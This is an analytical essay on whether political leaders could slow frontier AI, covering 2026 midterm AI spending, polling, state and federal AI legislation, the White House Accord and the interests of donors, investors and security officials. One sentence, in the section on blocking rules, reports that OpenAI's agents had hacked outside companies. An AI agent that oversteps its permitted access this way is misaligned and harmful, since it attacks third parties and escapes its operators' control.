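| Florida's 25th District | Scott Singer (Republican) | Public First | $857,000 | Lost, 46.4 to 51.5 |
| Nebraska, Senate | Pete Ricketts (Republican) | Public First | $274,000 | Won, 50.3 to 43.7 |

The candidates' party predicts these results better than which AI network backed them. Three of the four Republicans lost and the only Democrat won. In Florida, the candidate backed by the pro-regulation network lost to the one backed by its rival. Stan (2026) also notes in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that most Republicans backed by either network in the closest races lost.

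Leading the Future was also unlucky in its choice of party. By late October, groups favouring faster AI development had spent $18.5 million on Republicans and $11 million on Democrats (Rouhandeh, 2026, *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms*). In a strongly Democratic year, that spending would have produced expensive losses even if no voter had thought about AI.

South Carolina is the most plausible case of AI money hurting the candidate it was meant to help. Graham's Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, ran advertisements calling Graham "Data Center Darline" and accusing her of caring more about President Trump's data centre than about the cost of living. Andrews won by 4.4 points in a state that Republicans had expected to hold. If 1 percent of voters had switched from Graham to Andrews because of AI, the margin would have moved by 2 points, since each switch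 subtracts a vote from one candidate and adds one to the other. To decide the race, AI would have had to matter at least twice as much in South Carolina as in Cygnal's poll. That is quite possible, because few voters elsewhere had heard so much about AI. But Andrews's message combined data centres with prices and loyalty to Trump, so the effect of the data centre issue can't be separated from the effects of the other two.

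### Did AI cost Republicans Congress?

Before the election, Newsweek rated every member of Congress from 1 (AI sceptic) to 5 (AI booster) using their votes and public statements. Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) reports that 13 of the 15 House Republicans who had lost by publication were boosters. It concludes that the lawmakers keenest on AI were the most likely to lose.

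The figures don't include how many of the House Republicans who won were also boosters. If most Republicans in competitive seats had booster scores, most of those who lost would have had them too, whatever voters thought of AI. Republicans in Congress averaged 3.64 on data centres, which is on the booster side of the scale, while Democrats averaged 1.97. In a year when Republicans lost heavily, that difference alone would make boosters look unpopular. A fairer test would compare Republican boosters with Republican sceptics in equally competitive districts.

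The same problem affects the AI Policy Institute's January poll of ten House districts (AI Policy Institute, *New Polling*). Among likely voters there, 81 percent preferred guardrails on AI and 8 percent preferred no regulation. At least five of the ten districts then voted out a Republican whom Newsweek had rated a booster. The institute had chosen the districts because they were toss-ups, which are the first seats to change hands when the national mood shifts, so these defeats could reflect either a backlash against AI or a national swing.

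Campaigns believed the issue helped Democrats. One analysis quoted by Merchant found that Democrats in more than 130 races for Congress or governor had run advertisements against technology companies or data centres. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) concludes that anger about data centres helped Democrats win. Campaign professionals test their messages, so their choices are some evidence that the issue helped, though the advertisements may only have been a new way to talk about the cost of living.

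Others were more cautious. Halfway through the year, Axios judged in *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) that candidates were not clearly winning or losing on AI alone. Hiscott and Hendrycks, who work for the Center for AI Safety and welcomed the results, also say it is unclear how strongly AI affected the congressional elections. In *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, Gardner (2026) distinguishes AI's role in the campaign from its role in voters' decisions. AI could dominate the advertising without deciding many votes.

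Mamo works to elect Democrats, but he was wary of treating opposition to data centres as a national mandate. He said some parts of the country want the economic development, and he opposed a nationwide ban. His caution seems justified. Hardly anyone in the midterm contests proposed a pause on frontier AI, so a president would have little basis for citing the results as proof that voters wanted one.

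### Two governors who changed direction

The leaders who came closest to changing course on AI were two governors, Republican Greg Abbott of Texas and Democrat Josh Shapiro of Pennsylvania. Both became more sceptical of data centres as the election approached, and Abbott lost while Shapiro won.

Abbott's defeat has simpler explanations than voters punishing an unconvincing change of heart. It was a terrible year for Republicans, and his Democratic opponent opposed data centres more strongly than he did. Democrats with hard-line positions on data centres also won the governorships of Ohio and Georgia from Republicans (PBS News, *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead*, 2026). Texans who wanted limits could get more of them by voting for the challenger, so Abbott's shift may have won over few people, though it may still have narrowed his defeat.

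Shapiro was a Democrat seeking another term in a Democratic year and might have won without saying anything about data centres. Neither result shows what would have happened if the governor had stayed enthusiastic about them. The two cases are better evidence of how the governors expected voters to react. Both were experienced politicians, from opposite parties, and both apparently decided that looking inconsistent was less risky than looking too friendly to data centres. Mamo interpreted both shifts as signs of growing public resistance, but admitted that he hadn't seen the governors' private polling.

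### Which party voters trust

Democrats seem to have an advantage on AI, but its size depends on what pollsters ask about. In September, Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* found that Democrats had a "significant advantage" among 1,074 likely voters. The AP-NORC poll later that month found the parties almost level, but it included adults who might not vote.

The Democratic lead is larger on data centres. According to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge* (2026), voters in battleground contests preferred Democrats on the issue by 21 points in a Hart Research exit poll. Climate Power, an environmental group that opposes much of the administration's energy policy, released the result. This lead could fade, because Democrats had spent months attacking data centres and people who had just voted for a party may be inclined to prefer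 it on most issues.

Opinions about AI regulation are still less partisan than opinions about most other issues. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* asked respondents in early 2026 whether Kamala Harris would have done a better or worse job than Trump in eight policy areas. On AI regulation, 73 percent of Democrats and 8 percent of Republicans said better. That 65-point gap is large, but it was the smallest of the eight, and 24 percent of all respondents thought Harris would have done about the same as Trump.

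The local votes on data centre restrictions were even less partisan. Persily saw little difference between how Democratic and Republican areas voted. A Republican president who chose restraint might therefore find more support among Republican voters than the party's record in Congress suggests. Winning over Democrats would be harder, because they came to associate the AI industry with the president's party during the 2026 campaign.

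## Government decisions of 2025 and 2026 that tested the public's reaction

Elections turn on many issues besides AI, but a government decision about AI usually has a date, so opinion before and after it can be compared. In the cases below, from Washington, California and London, no leader gave up the aim of leading in AI, so they can't show whether voters would forgive a leader who broke a pledge to do so. They do give some indication of whether leaders lost support by blocking rules that most people wanted, or by taking a softer line on AI.

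### The Senate vote and the executive order

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed President Trump's main tax and spending bill with a clause that would have stopped states from enforcing their own AI laws for ten years. Supporters argued that American companies couldn't win a race with China while obeying 50 sets of rules. According to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump’s Tax Bill* (2025), the clause was the top priority for Microsoft, Meta and other large technology companies, and White House advisers Michael Kratsios and David Sacks backed it.

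State politicians from both parties objected to the proposed moratorium on state AI regulation. Inside Privacy's *Senate nixes state AI enforcement moratorium for now* lists legislators from all 50 states, 40 state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors among the opponents. A few Republicans in Congress worried about deepfakes (realistic AI-generated imitations of people), jobs and states' rights, as The Markup's *State AI regulations safe after Senate strips moratorium from big beautiful bill* (2025) reports. Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene of Georgia threatened to vote against the whole bill if the moratorium stayed in, according to CNN's *US Senate votes to strike controversial AI regulation moratorium* (2025).

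Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, first agreed with Ted Cruz, the moratorium's main advocate in the Senate, on a five-year version that exempted certain state laws. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the commerce committee, called the compromise "just another giveaway to tech companies", according to IAPP's *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law as compromise falls through*. The deal collapsed during an all-night session. Blackburn then joined Cantwell in proposing to remove the moratorium, and early on 1 July the Senate agreed by 99 votes to 1.

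The 99-1 margin exaggerates how strongly senators opposed the moratorium. A five-year version had still looked possible shortly before the vote, and once that deal failed, senators had little reason to join the losing side. Even Cruz voted to remove the moratorium. The senators hadn't turned against the AI race either. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote* quotes Cantwell as wanting a federal framework that "accelerates U.S. leadership".

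Trump returned to the idea in December 2025, after Congress had again failed to pass it. He signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. He also threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states whose laws the administration considered too burdensome. The order's stated aim was to strengthen America's "global AI dominance". Some Republicans objected, including Governor Ron DeSantis of Florida, who argued that a president can't override state legislatures by executive order.

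Neither episode visibly changed Trump's overall approval rating. In monthly surveys of registered voters by Harvard CAPS/Harris Poll (2026), it was 46 percent in June 2025 and 47 percent in July and August. It was 47 percent in December and 45 percent in January.

Opinion of AI itself changed much more between the two decisions. In late July 2025, three weeks after the Senate vote, 48 percent of registered voters thought AI programs like ChatGPT were good for America and 28 percent thought they were bad. By mid-December, a week after the executive order, 41 percent thought they were good and 40 percent thought they were bad, according to Napolitan News Service's *Survey of 1,000 Registered Voters* (2025). Opinion had almost five months to shift, so the order probably explains little of the change.

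### California's veto and second attempt

Governor Gavin Newsom of California, a Democrat, vetoed a bill on frontier AI and then signed a milder one. The first bill, SB 1047, passed the state legislature in August 2024 and covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required developers to assess whether a model could help cause a catastrophe, such as a biological weapons attack, and to be able to shut the model down. Newsom vetoed it on 29 September, arguing that rules for only the largest models could give the public a false sense of security because smaller ones might prove just as dangerous. He also noted that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies.

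Poll results on SB 1047 depended on who paid for the poll. Surveys for groups that supported the bill found large majorities in favour. A poll for the California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill, described it less favourably and found more people against it than for it. Most respondents probably knew little about the bill beyond what the pollsters told them.

Exactly a year after vetoing SB 1047, Newsom signed SB 53. The law requires the largest developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and report serious safety incidents to the state, and it bars them from punishing employees who raise safety concerns. Unlike SB 1047, it doesn't require them to be able to shut a model down. Newsom presented the law as a way for California to protect the public and still lead the industry.

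Newsom had prepared well for the change of course. After the veto, he promised to keep working on legislation and asked a group of AI experts for advice. Their June 2025 report recommended more transparency, and SB 53 followed much of its advice. This resembles the version of the military experiment in which the president cited new information and expert agreement, and backing down did no harm. The reversal was also easier to defend because Newsom had never promised to leave frontier AI unregulated.

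Neither decision had an obvious effect on Newsom's popularity. His approval in California rose during 2025, but his fight with Trump over congressional districts seems a much more likely reason than an AI law. Term limits kept Newsom from running for governor again in 2026, so no election tested either decision. SB 53 also left companies free to train more powerful models, so voters who wanted frontier AI slowed down had little reason to be grateful for it.

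### From "dominance" to the White House Accord

Trump's tone on AI changed only partly and unevenly. By the spring of 2026 he was reportedly considering government oversight of new models, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *The government hasn’t done enough to regulate AI, most Americans say*. Yet in mid-September he was still playing down worries about AI and arguing that the country had to beat China, as Raw Story's *'People despise Trump' on red hot issue sweeping the nation* (2026) reports. On 25 September, during Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, he promised to leave the regulation of advanced AI "exactly where it is", according to Mills's *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement* (2026).

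Four days later Trump and the heads of leading technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to adopt voluntary safeguards and oversee their own systems, and Trump called the arrangement "morally binding" (EconoTimes' *Poll Finds 56% Disapprove of Trump's Handling of Artificial Intelligence* (2026)). *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised the administration for preferring to work with AI companies rather than regulate them. Trump had accepted that AI needed some safeguards, but not that the government should limit how powerful it could become.

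Trump and Xi's first talks on AI guardrails in 2026 ended without a signed agreement, according to Stan's *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (2026). In September they agreed on a channel for handling AI-related incidents, but CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports no major breakthroughs. On 19 November they met in Shenzhen and agreed to establish "minimum guardrails", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026).

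After the meeting, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described only one specific commitment, that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. He said this had "nothing to do with competition", and that American companies needed to keep their lead as the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. Three days before the meeting, the Commerce Department had tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). A president could defend all of this as part of winning the race, so it hardly breaks the leadership pledge.

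Critics didn't treat it as a broken pledge either. A Newsweek commentary summarised by Newsroom America (2026) argued that morality was a poor way to regulate frontier AI, a complaint about too little restraint. The *Trump-Xi Summit Scorecard* (2026) from the Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democrats, accused the administration of trading long-term leverage over China for temporary truces and photo opportunities. This is closer to the attack Fearon expected from a leader's opponents, because it portrays the president as weak towards a rival. But the complaint was that Trump had struck a poor bargain, and the scorecard listed AI among the areas where he had won nothing meaningful.

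### Approval or inattention

If voters had welcomed the softer line, Trump's ratings on AI should have improved after the accord. Three polls from the autumn of 2026, including UMass Poll's *Just 1 in 9 Americans Support AI Data Center Construction* (2026) and Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump’s Handling* (2026), allow a rough before-and-after comparison. The table gives percentages. UMass asked whether Trump had handled AI well or poorly. The column before the source leaves out people who gave no clear view, because their number varied between polls.

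| When | Approve | Disapprove | Approve, among those with a view | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published 14 September | 23 | 57 | 29 | UMass Poll |
| 1 to 5 October | 33 | 52 | 39 | Navigator Research |
| November | 26 | 56 | 32 | EconoTimes |

Among people with a view, approval was 29 percent about two weeks before the accord, 39 percent just after it in October, and 32 percent in November. The October figure could reflect brief reassurance or just Navigator's methods. Labow reports that 31 percent of all adults approved in the AP-NORC poll, which ended the day before the accord, so Navigator's 33 percent a few days later was hardly an improvement. Navigator did find that opinion of AI itself had improved since its September survey, especially among Republicans, who went from almost evenly divided to 54 percent favourable and 39 percent unfavourable. But that only returned Republicans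 to roughly where they had been in December 2025, so it may have had little to do with the accord.

The November result comes from a Reuters/Ipsos poll of registered voters, published by Ipsos (2026) and taken after a bad election for the president's party. In that poll, 36 percent approved of Trump overall, 41 percent approved of him on immigration, 29 percent on the economy, 26 percent on AI and 23 percent on the cost of living. AI was among his weaker issues, but voters weren't singling it out.

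Many people had hardly noticed the accord. In early October, 59 percent told Navigator that they had heard little or nothing about Trump's summit with technology companies and the executive order signed there, although 83 percent were hearing news about AI.

Even a fairly strong reward or punishment among attentive voters could have gone unnoticed. If the accord had changed approval by 10 points among the 41 percent who had heard more than a little about it, and not at all among everyone else, national approval would have moved by about 4 points. That is too small a change to detect by comparing polls from different organisations.

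Inattention explains the lack of backlash better than approval does. After the accord, most voters in the poll quoted by Political Wire still believed the administration wasn't taking AI's risks seriously enough. People who want binding rules can dislike a voluntary accord without being angry that the president signed it. Voters who care most about beating China had little to object to, because the companies could carry on much as before.

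The talks with Xi could have caused more trouble. In a November poll, 60 percent of Americans considered China unfriendly or an enemy, and only 21 percent called it friendly or an ally (YouGov, *Americans are divided about Trump's meeting with Xi and Putin*, 2026). But people can distrust China and still support dealing with it. In September, more than half of Americans supported cooperation and engagement with China, including a growing number of Republicans (Kafura, *As Fears of China Wane, Americans Favor Greater Engagement with Beijing*, 2026).

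Polls taken just after the Shenzhen meeting gave conflicting results on whether Trump gained support. From 20 to 23 November, Harvard CAPS/Harris Poll found his overall approval at 41 percent, up 2 points from October. YouGov's *Trump approval, summit in China, outages, measles, Grand Theft Auto, Thanksgiving* (2026) reported a new low in his net approval over the same four days. Even the increase is poor evidence that voters liked the talks, because his approval rose by 4 points on foreign affairs but also by 4 on immigration and 5 on the economy. Something other than the summit was probably responsible.

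### Britain's missing bill

The British government has disappointed supporters of AI regulation by delaying it. Labour promised binding rules in its 2024 manifesto and repeated the promise in its first programme for Parliament after winning the election. In 2025, ministers postponed the bill, reportedly in part to stay close to the Trump administration.

In September 2026 a UK government spokesperson said that ministers "should not assume that the existing framework will always be sufficient" (Business Quarter, *UK leaves door open to further AI regulation*, 2026). The following month, the government proposed a new clause for a cybersecurity bill. The clause would give ministers broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems, according to Smith's *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (2026). But Breese's *UK wants to lead the world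 on frontier AI safety* (2026) reports that the government was still struggling to agree on how far its rules should go and which risks they should cover.

On 6 December Business Secretary Jonathan Reynolds ruled out a law to slow frontier AI. He told the BBC that the government understood the public demand for action, but that a law would be "counterproductive" if it cut Britain off from the best models, which American and Chinese companies build. He argued that no single country could solve the problem by passing a law (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *UK Rejects New Law to Slow Frontier AI*).

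Large majorities in the British polls wanted stronger laws, but none of the questions described earlier covered whether people would accept losing models they already used at work. Support would probably be lower if stronger laws meant losing those models, though Reynolds didn't show that a British law would make companies withdraw them.

It is also hard to tell whether the government has lost votes over the delay. When a bill is repeatedly postponed, voters have no single event to be angry about, and pollsters have no clear date for comparing opinion before and after. Voters who have left Labour had many reasons besides AI, which few Britons name as their biggest concern. By continuing to say that they may legislate later, ministers can also avoid admitting that they have broken the manifesto promise.

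### The price of blocking rules

In May 2025, shortly before the Senate vote, Brookings' *The coming AI backlash will shape future regulation* (2025) predicted that politicians who dismissed worries about technology would risk losing credibility. Trump's ratings on AI offer some support for this. In the UMass polls, the share of Americans who thought Trump had handled AI poorly rose from 50 percent in March 2026 to 57 percent in September. His overall approval in the Harvard CAPS/Harris surveys barely moved over the same months, from 43 percent to 42, so his worsening ratings on AI don't seem to be just part of a general loss of popularity.

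The attempts to block state laws may have contributed, but so may the spread of data centres and the news in July that OpenAI's agents had hacked outside companies. The damage was mostly confined to opinions about AI, as one would expect if people disliked the president's policy but cared more about other issues.

Democrats were slow to benefit. In April 2026, four months after the executive order, 51 percent of registered voters thought Democrats would handle AI better and 46 percent chose Republicans, within the margin of error (Fox News, 2026). In Navigator's October survey, where people didn't have to choose a party, Democrats led by 32 percent to 23. But 44 percent trusted neither party on AI or weren't sure, compared with 20 percent on immigration and 26 percent on jobs and the economy. An unpopular position on AI does less harm to a leader when voters don't see the opposition as a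 better choice.

The political damage may look small partly because politicians avoided the riskiest choices. Senators dropped the moratorium before voters could punish them for passing it, Newsom signed a milder law after his veto, and British ministers have postponed their bill without openly abandoning their promise to regulate. A government that openly repealed popular safety rules might suffer more. Leaders' caution has also left voters' reaction to real restraint untested, because safety plans, voluntary safeguards and incident channels let them respond to public concern while companies keep building more powerful models.

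## Party elites, industry, investors and security officials as audiences

Most Americans heard little about the White House accord, but the AI companies whose leaders signed it had good reason to study it. People who follow a policy closely can punish a leader for it long before an election. If enough of them want the AI race to continue, a leader might refuse to slow it even when most voters would approve of a slowdown.

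### Why presidents listen to insiders

Elizabeth Saunders, a political scientist at Columbia University, makes a similar argument about war. *The insiders' game* argues that presidential advisers, legislators and military officials constrain decisions about war and peace more than the public does. At a book launch transcribed in Brookings' *The Insiders’ Game* (2024), Saunders explained that voters get their say only every two or four years and rarely base it on foreign policy, while presidents deal constantly with insiders, who have many more ways to help or hurt them. A president can also bargain with insiders individually, by offering a promotion or a policy concession. President Obama's security team disagreed widely about sending more troops to Afghanistan in 2009, but they all attended his announcement and supported the decision.

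Saunders thinks this bargaining makes it easier for presidents to enter wars than to avoid them. Democratic presidents worry about looking weak, so they appoint hawks, whose advice they then have to take seriously. The most useful endorsement for staying out of a war would come from a famous hawk such as John Bolton, but hawks demand a lot in return. Doves are easier to win over to a war, since a president can offer to seek a vote in Congress or at the United Nations.

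A Democratic president who wanted to slow AI could easily have the same problem. Appointing officials who are tough on China would protect the president from looking naive, but those officials might oppose the slowdown. A Republican would need that protection less.

A dovish president can also accept the political damage, as President Biden did by leaving Afghanistan in 2021. Most Americans had wanted to leave, but the journalist Edward Luce pointed out at the Brookings event that Biden's net approval had been positive until the withdrawal and negative ever since. People may have objected more to the chaos than to the decision, but the precedent could still worry a president planning a popular AI pause.

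Voters still matter in Saunders's account, because they leave foreign policy to insiders and rely on them to raise the alarm when something goes badly wrong. Insiders' power over a president therefore depends partly on what voters would think if they were paying attention. A senator who called an AI agreement a surrender to China might do the most harm by getting voters to notice the agreement.

### Whose preferences become policy

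Jacobs and Page (2005), in *Who Influences U.S. Foreign Policy?*, used three decades of surveys to test whose preferences best accounted for those of American policymakers. Business leaders with international interests had the largest effect, followed by experts, though business may have influenced the experts too. Labour had a smaller effect, and the general public's was usually considerably smaller still. The surveys can't fully show whether business leaders influenced policymakers, because both may have reached the same view independently. But if the ranking is roughly right, the opinions of AI executives and researchers matter a great deal.

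The political scientist Martin Gilens reached a starker conclusion about American policy in general: when rich and poor disagreed, policy followed the affluent and seemed almost unrelated to what everyone else wanted. He collected polls on 1,779 proposed policies from 1981 to 2002, estimated support for each among people with low, middle and high incomes, and checked whether it became law within four years. Rich and poor agreed about many of the proposals, so he based this conclusion on those where their support differed by more than 10 percentage points.

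In *How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation*, Enns (2026) argues that Gilens's choice of policies produced this result. The invented example below shows the problem, with all figures in percentages.

| Policy | Support among low-income people | Support among affluent people | Chance of becoming law |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 50 | 30 |
| B | 50 | 70 | 40 |
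| C | 50 | 30 | 20 |
| D | 70 | 50 | 30 |

As low-income support rises from 30 to 50 to 70 percent, the average chance of becoming law stays at 30 percent. As affluent support rises through the same levels, the chance goes from 20 to 30 to 40 percent. Lawmakers could still be responding to everyone equally, even though these averages make them seem to ignore the poor. The affluent like A and B more than the poor do, while the poor like C and D more than the affluent do. Within each pair, the policy with more support in both groups has the better chance. Some other advantage could be adding 10 points to the chances of A and B, which would hide this pattern in the averages. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox.

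Either explanation fits all four policies exactly, and Enns accepts that Gilens's data can't show which income group has more influence. He found that policy did follow the preferences of the public as a whole, even after he accounted for business and other interest groups. He also lists several earlier studies that found similar responsiveness across income groups. *When do the Rich Win?*, a reply to Gilens and his co-author Benjamin Page, is by the same researchers as one of those studies.

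The statistician Andrew Gelman challenged Enns's interpretation in a blog exchange, *Is government policy actually “virtually unrelated…”?* (2026), pointing out that policies the affluent prefer are still more likely to become law, which is close to what most people had understood Gilens to mean. Enns replied that this advantage would differ from lawmakers ignoring everyone else, and that nobody has explained it.

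Both agreed that the data couldn't measure the influence of the very rich. Gilens's affluent group represents families earning about $155,000 a year in 2022, which two schoolteachers could earn together. The investors who finance AI super PACs are much richer. The research therefore gives a president some reason to expect public opinion on AI to matter, but it doesn't rule out that a few donors matter more.

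An experiment on members of the Israeli parliament gives more direct evidence that politicians watch voters. Tomz, Weeks and Yarhi-Milo (2019), in *Public Opinion and Decisions About Military Force in Democracies*, described a crisis to the members and varied what they read about public opinion. Members were more willing to use force when the public favoured it, and they expected defying the public to do them serious political damage. But Israelis care intensely about security, whereas few people name AI as the reason for their vote, so politicians probably expect a much smaller penalty for ignoring voters on AI.

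### Do insiders react differently?

If insiders and voters respond to events similarly, experiments on ordinary people are a fair guide to both. The political scientist Joshua Kertzer compared political elites with the public using experiments that researchers had run on both. Marginal Revolution's *Are the elites worse than you think?* (2020) quotes his conclusion that political scientists overstate the gaps between the two groups. Many differences in attitude arise because elites are different kinds of people, not because they know more about the subject.

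Joshua Kertzer compared 162 experimental effects and found a clear difference between elites and the public in only 19, or 12 percent. That result survived most of the checks in Guntermann and Lenz's (2022) *Replication of “Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior” by Joshua Kertzer*. But they also found that most of the experiments hardly affected anyone, which is a weakness because two groups that both ignore a piece of information will seem to respond to it alike. Of the 139 effects they considered relevant, only 28 were statistically significant among the public and 30 among elites.

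Elites responded differently from the public on 12 of the 28 effects that were significant for the public, and the public responded differently from elites on 19 of the 30 that were significant for elites. These numbers are small, and choosing effects because they were significant in one group tends to exaggerate the difference from the other. Still, the results are a reason to doubt that insiders would forgive a broken AI pledge as readily as voters would.

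The evidence that elites and the public are similar is stronger for attitudes. In surveys from 1975 to 2018, the correlation between elite and public views on foreign policy was as low as 0.38 in one year, but never below 0.76 after Kertzer adjusted for demographic differences. This suggests that elites' weaker preference for safety in the seven-country experiment on AI rules could reflect their social position more than any special understanding of AI. A president would therefore have some reason to be sceptical of advisers who considered public fears uninformed.

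### Industry donors

Super PACs are the AI industry's most visible way to punish politicians. The Financial Times' *Democrats fear Big Tech lobby groups as AI fight looms* reports that groups promoting the industry had raised more than $300 million by the spring of 2026. Leading the Future raised $140 million of this from donors including the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman. Its co-head, Josh Vlasto, said it had targeted Alex Bores as the "puppet of an extreme movement", meaning activists who want immediate curbs on AI development. Urwin's *These Super PACs Are Plotting an AI Regulation Showdown in 2026* describes separate super PACs that Meta set up for state politics.

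The threat of spending by these groups deterred politicians even where the groups spent nothing. Leading consultants advised Democrats planning to run for office not to antagonise them, although the party's polling found wide support for tougher rules. Alex Jacquez, a former White House adviser, told the Financial Times that candidates saw little benefit in risking $20 million of hostile spending and often found it "easier to say nothing". Senator Mark Kelly of Arizona said the threat affected both parties.

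A politician who expected AI to move few votes had good reason to say nothing about it. A candidate who demanded tough rules would gain little from people who voted mainly on prices, and might provoke attack ads about an unrelated weakness. An observer quoted in Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026) thought the super PACs had fought over Bores mostly to send other candidates a message, since one new member of Congress would have had little effect on AI law.

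Candidates had learned from the cryptocurrency industry to fear super PAC spending. In 2024 that industry's main super PAC, Fairshake, helped defeat Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio, a longtime critic. Two years later Brown ran for Ohio's other Senate seat and won, although the industry spent $64 million to stop him. White argues that these groups' influence in Congress rests largely on lawmakers' fear of them, and that such losses have weakened it.

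AI donors also became more careful. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, found that the two main AI networks had put only 5 percent of their direct spending into contested general-election races by late October. In the primaries, they had spent more than two-fifths of their money on Bores's race alone. Rick Claypool of Public Citizen thought the companies had underestimated how much people disliked the spread of data centres. The donors may also have preferred to back likely winners. Either way, a super PAC's threats, like those of Fearon's leader, lose force if it stops carrying them out.

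The donors' threats didn't silence Democrats for long, since many were attacking technology companies and data centres by the autumn. But proposals to limit frontier models were still rare. The industry may have kept most of its influence over what companies can train, even if it lost the argument over where to build data centres.

Donors can't easily threaten this White House, either. The AI super PAC Leading the Future started in August 2025 with plans to support candidates from both parties. An official then warned its donors to "think twice about getting on the wrong side of Trump world", according to *White House Warns Silicon Valley Donors Over Bipartisan AI Super PAC*. Companies that need permits, contracts and export licences have good reason to take such a warning seriously.

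A president who chose restraint might attract some of the industry's money. Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First, which planned advertisements thanking Senator Blackburn for her work on technology policy. But Anthropic barred Public First from spending the donation on elections, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave only $1 million to the super PACs in Public First's network. Far less money is available to support restraint than Leading the Future has raised, and a politician would be unwise to count on it.

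### Investors

Investors can react to a government decision within minutes and without organising. If they expected a pause to reduce AI companies' profits, they would sell the shares. Axios reports that roughly 40 percent of the US stock market is tied to AI, and that a record one-third of the country's wealth depends on the same shares. If those shares fell by 20 percent and nothing else changed, the whole market would fall by about 8 percent and national wealth by nearly 7 percent. Some voters who had wanted AI to slow down would lose retirement savings.

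President Trump has already backed down under pressure from investors. In April 2025 he announced sweeping tariffs. A week later, after share prices plunged and government bonds sold off, he suspended most of them for 90 days. He said people were getting "yippy". Investors had punished him for keeping a promise, and the prospect of further losses helped push him to break it. With an AI pause, investors would instead be punishing a leader for abandoning the pledge.

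The reaction of industry and investors would depend a lot on the kind of restraint. Chipmakers and data centre builders would lose most from limits on training larger models, since their sales depend on companies spending ever more. Companies that sell AI services might do better than expected if they could keep selling existing models and spend less on new ones. An agreed slowdown would also hurt a company less than a pause it had to make alone.

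Investors could also come to want limits, because a serious AI accident could destroy market value too and might bring harsher rules than a planned slowdown would. But fund managers have to worry about this year's returns, so it is hard for them to give up profits for protection against a disaster that may never come. A president would probably expect investors to object first and appreciate the benefits later, if at all.

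### Security officials and China hawks

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has argued against a pause on security grounds. "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," he said, as quoted in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. He added that if China pulled ahead in AI, "nothing else matters". A verified pause that China joined would remove the first objection, but someone who thinks losing the race would be worse than any danger in running it is harder to persuade.

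Alex Zhao, a research scientist at OpenAI, compared the AI race to the Manhattan Project and warned that fear of falling behind could make governments tolerate catastrophic risks. An official who agreed with him would still have to persuade colleagues whose job is to prepare for China's next advance.

Security officials can punish a president by testifying against an agreement, leaking their objections or resigning. They would have the most leverage over an agreement that needed Senate approval, as the military chiefs did over Kennedy's test ban.

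Yet security worries have already led the Trump administration to hold back AI companies. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that for about two months in mid-2026 the administration restricted which frontier models companies could release. Anthropic suspended two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for several weeks to comply with export controls. OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 after officials decided that it had similar capabilities. Earlier in the year, Anthropic had disclosed that another of its models had found security flaws that had gone unnoticed in widely used software for almost two decades.

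These decisions limited who could use the models but not how powerful a model a company could train. They were also consistent with the leadership pledge, since keeping an American model away from hostile governments helps preserve America's lead. But they suggest that security officials don't all oppose restraint. Some may object to slower development and still want the government to be able to stop a release.

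The views of senior military and intelligence officials on a pause in training are much less clear, because few have discussed it in public. Saunders's account suggests that a president would benefit most from the support of someone known for being tough on China, who could say that a verified agreement served American security.

### Divided parties

Neither party has a settled position on AI. In January 2026, Axios' *Inside Democrats' AI division* (2026) described a split between Democrats who wanted to challenge technology billionaires and those who preferred a message friendlier to innovation. Advocacy groups complained that the leaders of a new Democratic commission on AI had close ties to the industry. Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez later promised to take no money from AI interests and urged other candidates to do the same. A Democratic president who slowed AI would please her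 wing of the party but might lose some of the moderates needed to pass a law.

Republicans disagree for other reasons. Some of Trump's usual allies believe in states' rights or think he has neglected working-class voters in favour of technology companies. Republican governors and legislators acted on such objections in 2025 by helping to defeat the moratorium on state AI laws. Their resistance made it politically damaging for the president to block rules, but they wouldn't necessarily support him if he imposed national limits. A governor who wants to regulate AI locally may dislike a powerful federal regulator just as much.

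David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, became the best-known Republican opponent of a managed slowdown. In September he told CBS News that fear of AI was "becoming a panic" (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*). He also argued that AI companies worried about the pace could slow themselves down (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). He wanted product liability, which makes companies pay for the harm they cause, instead of government approval of new models.

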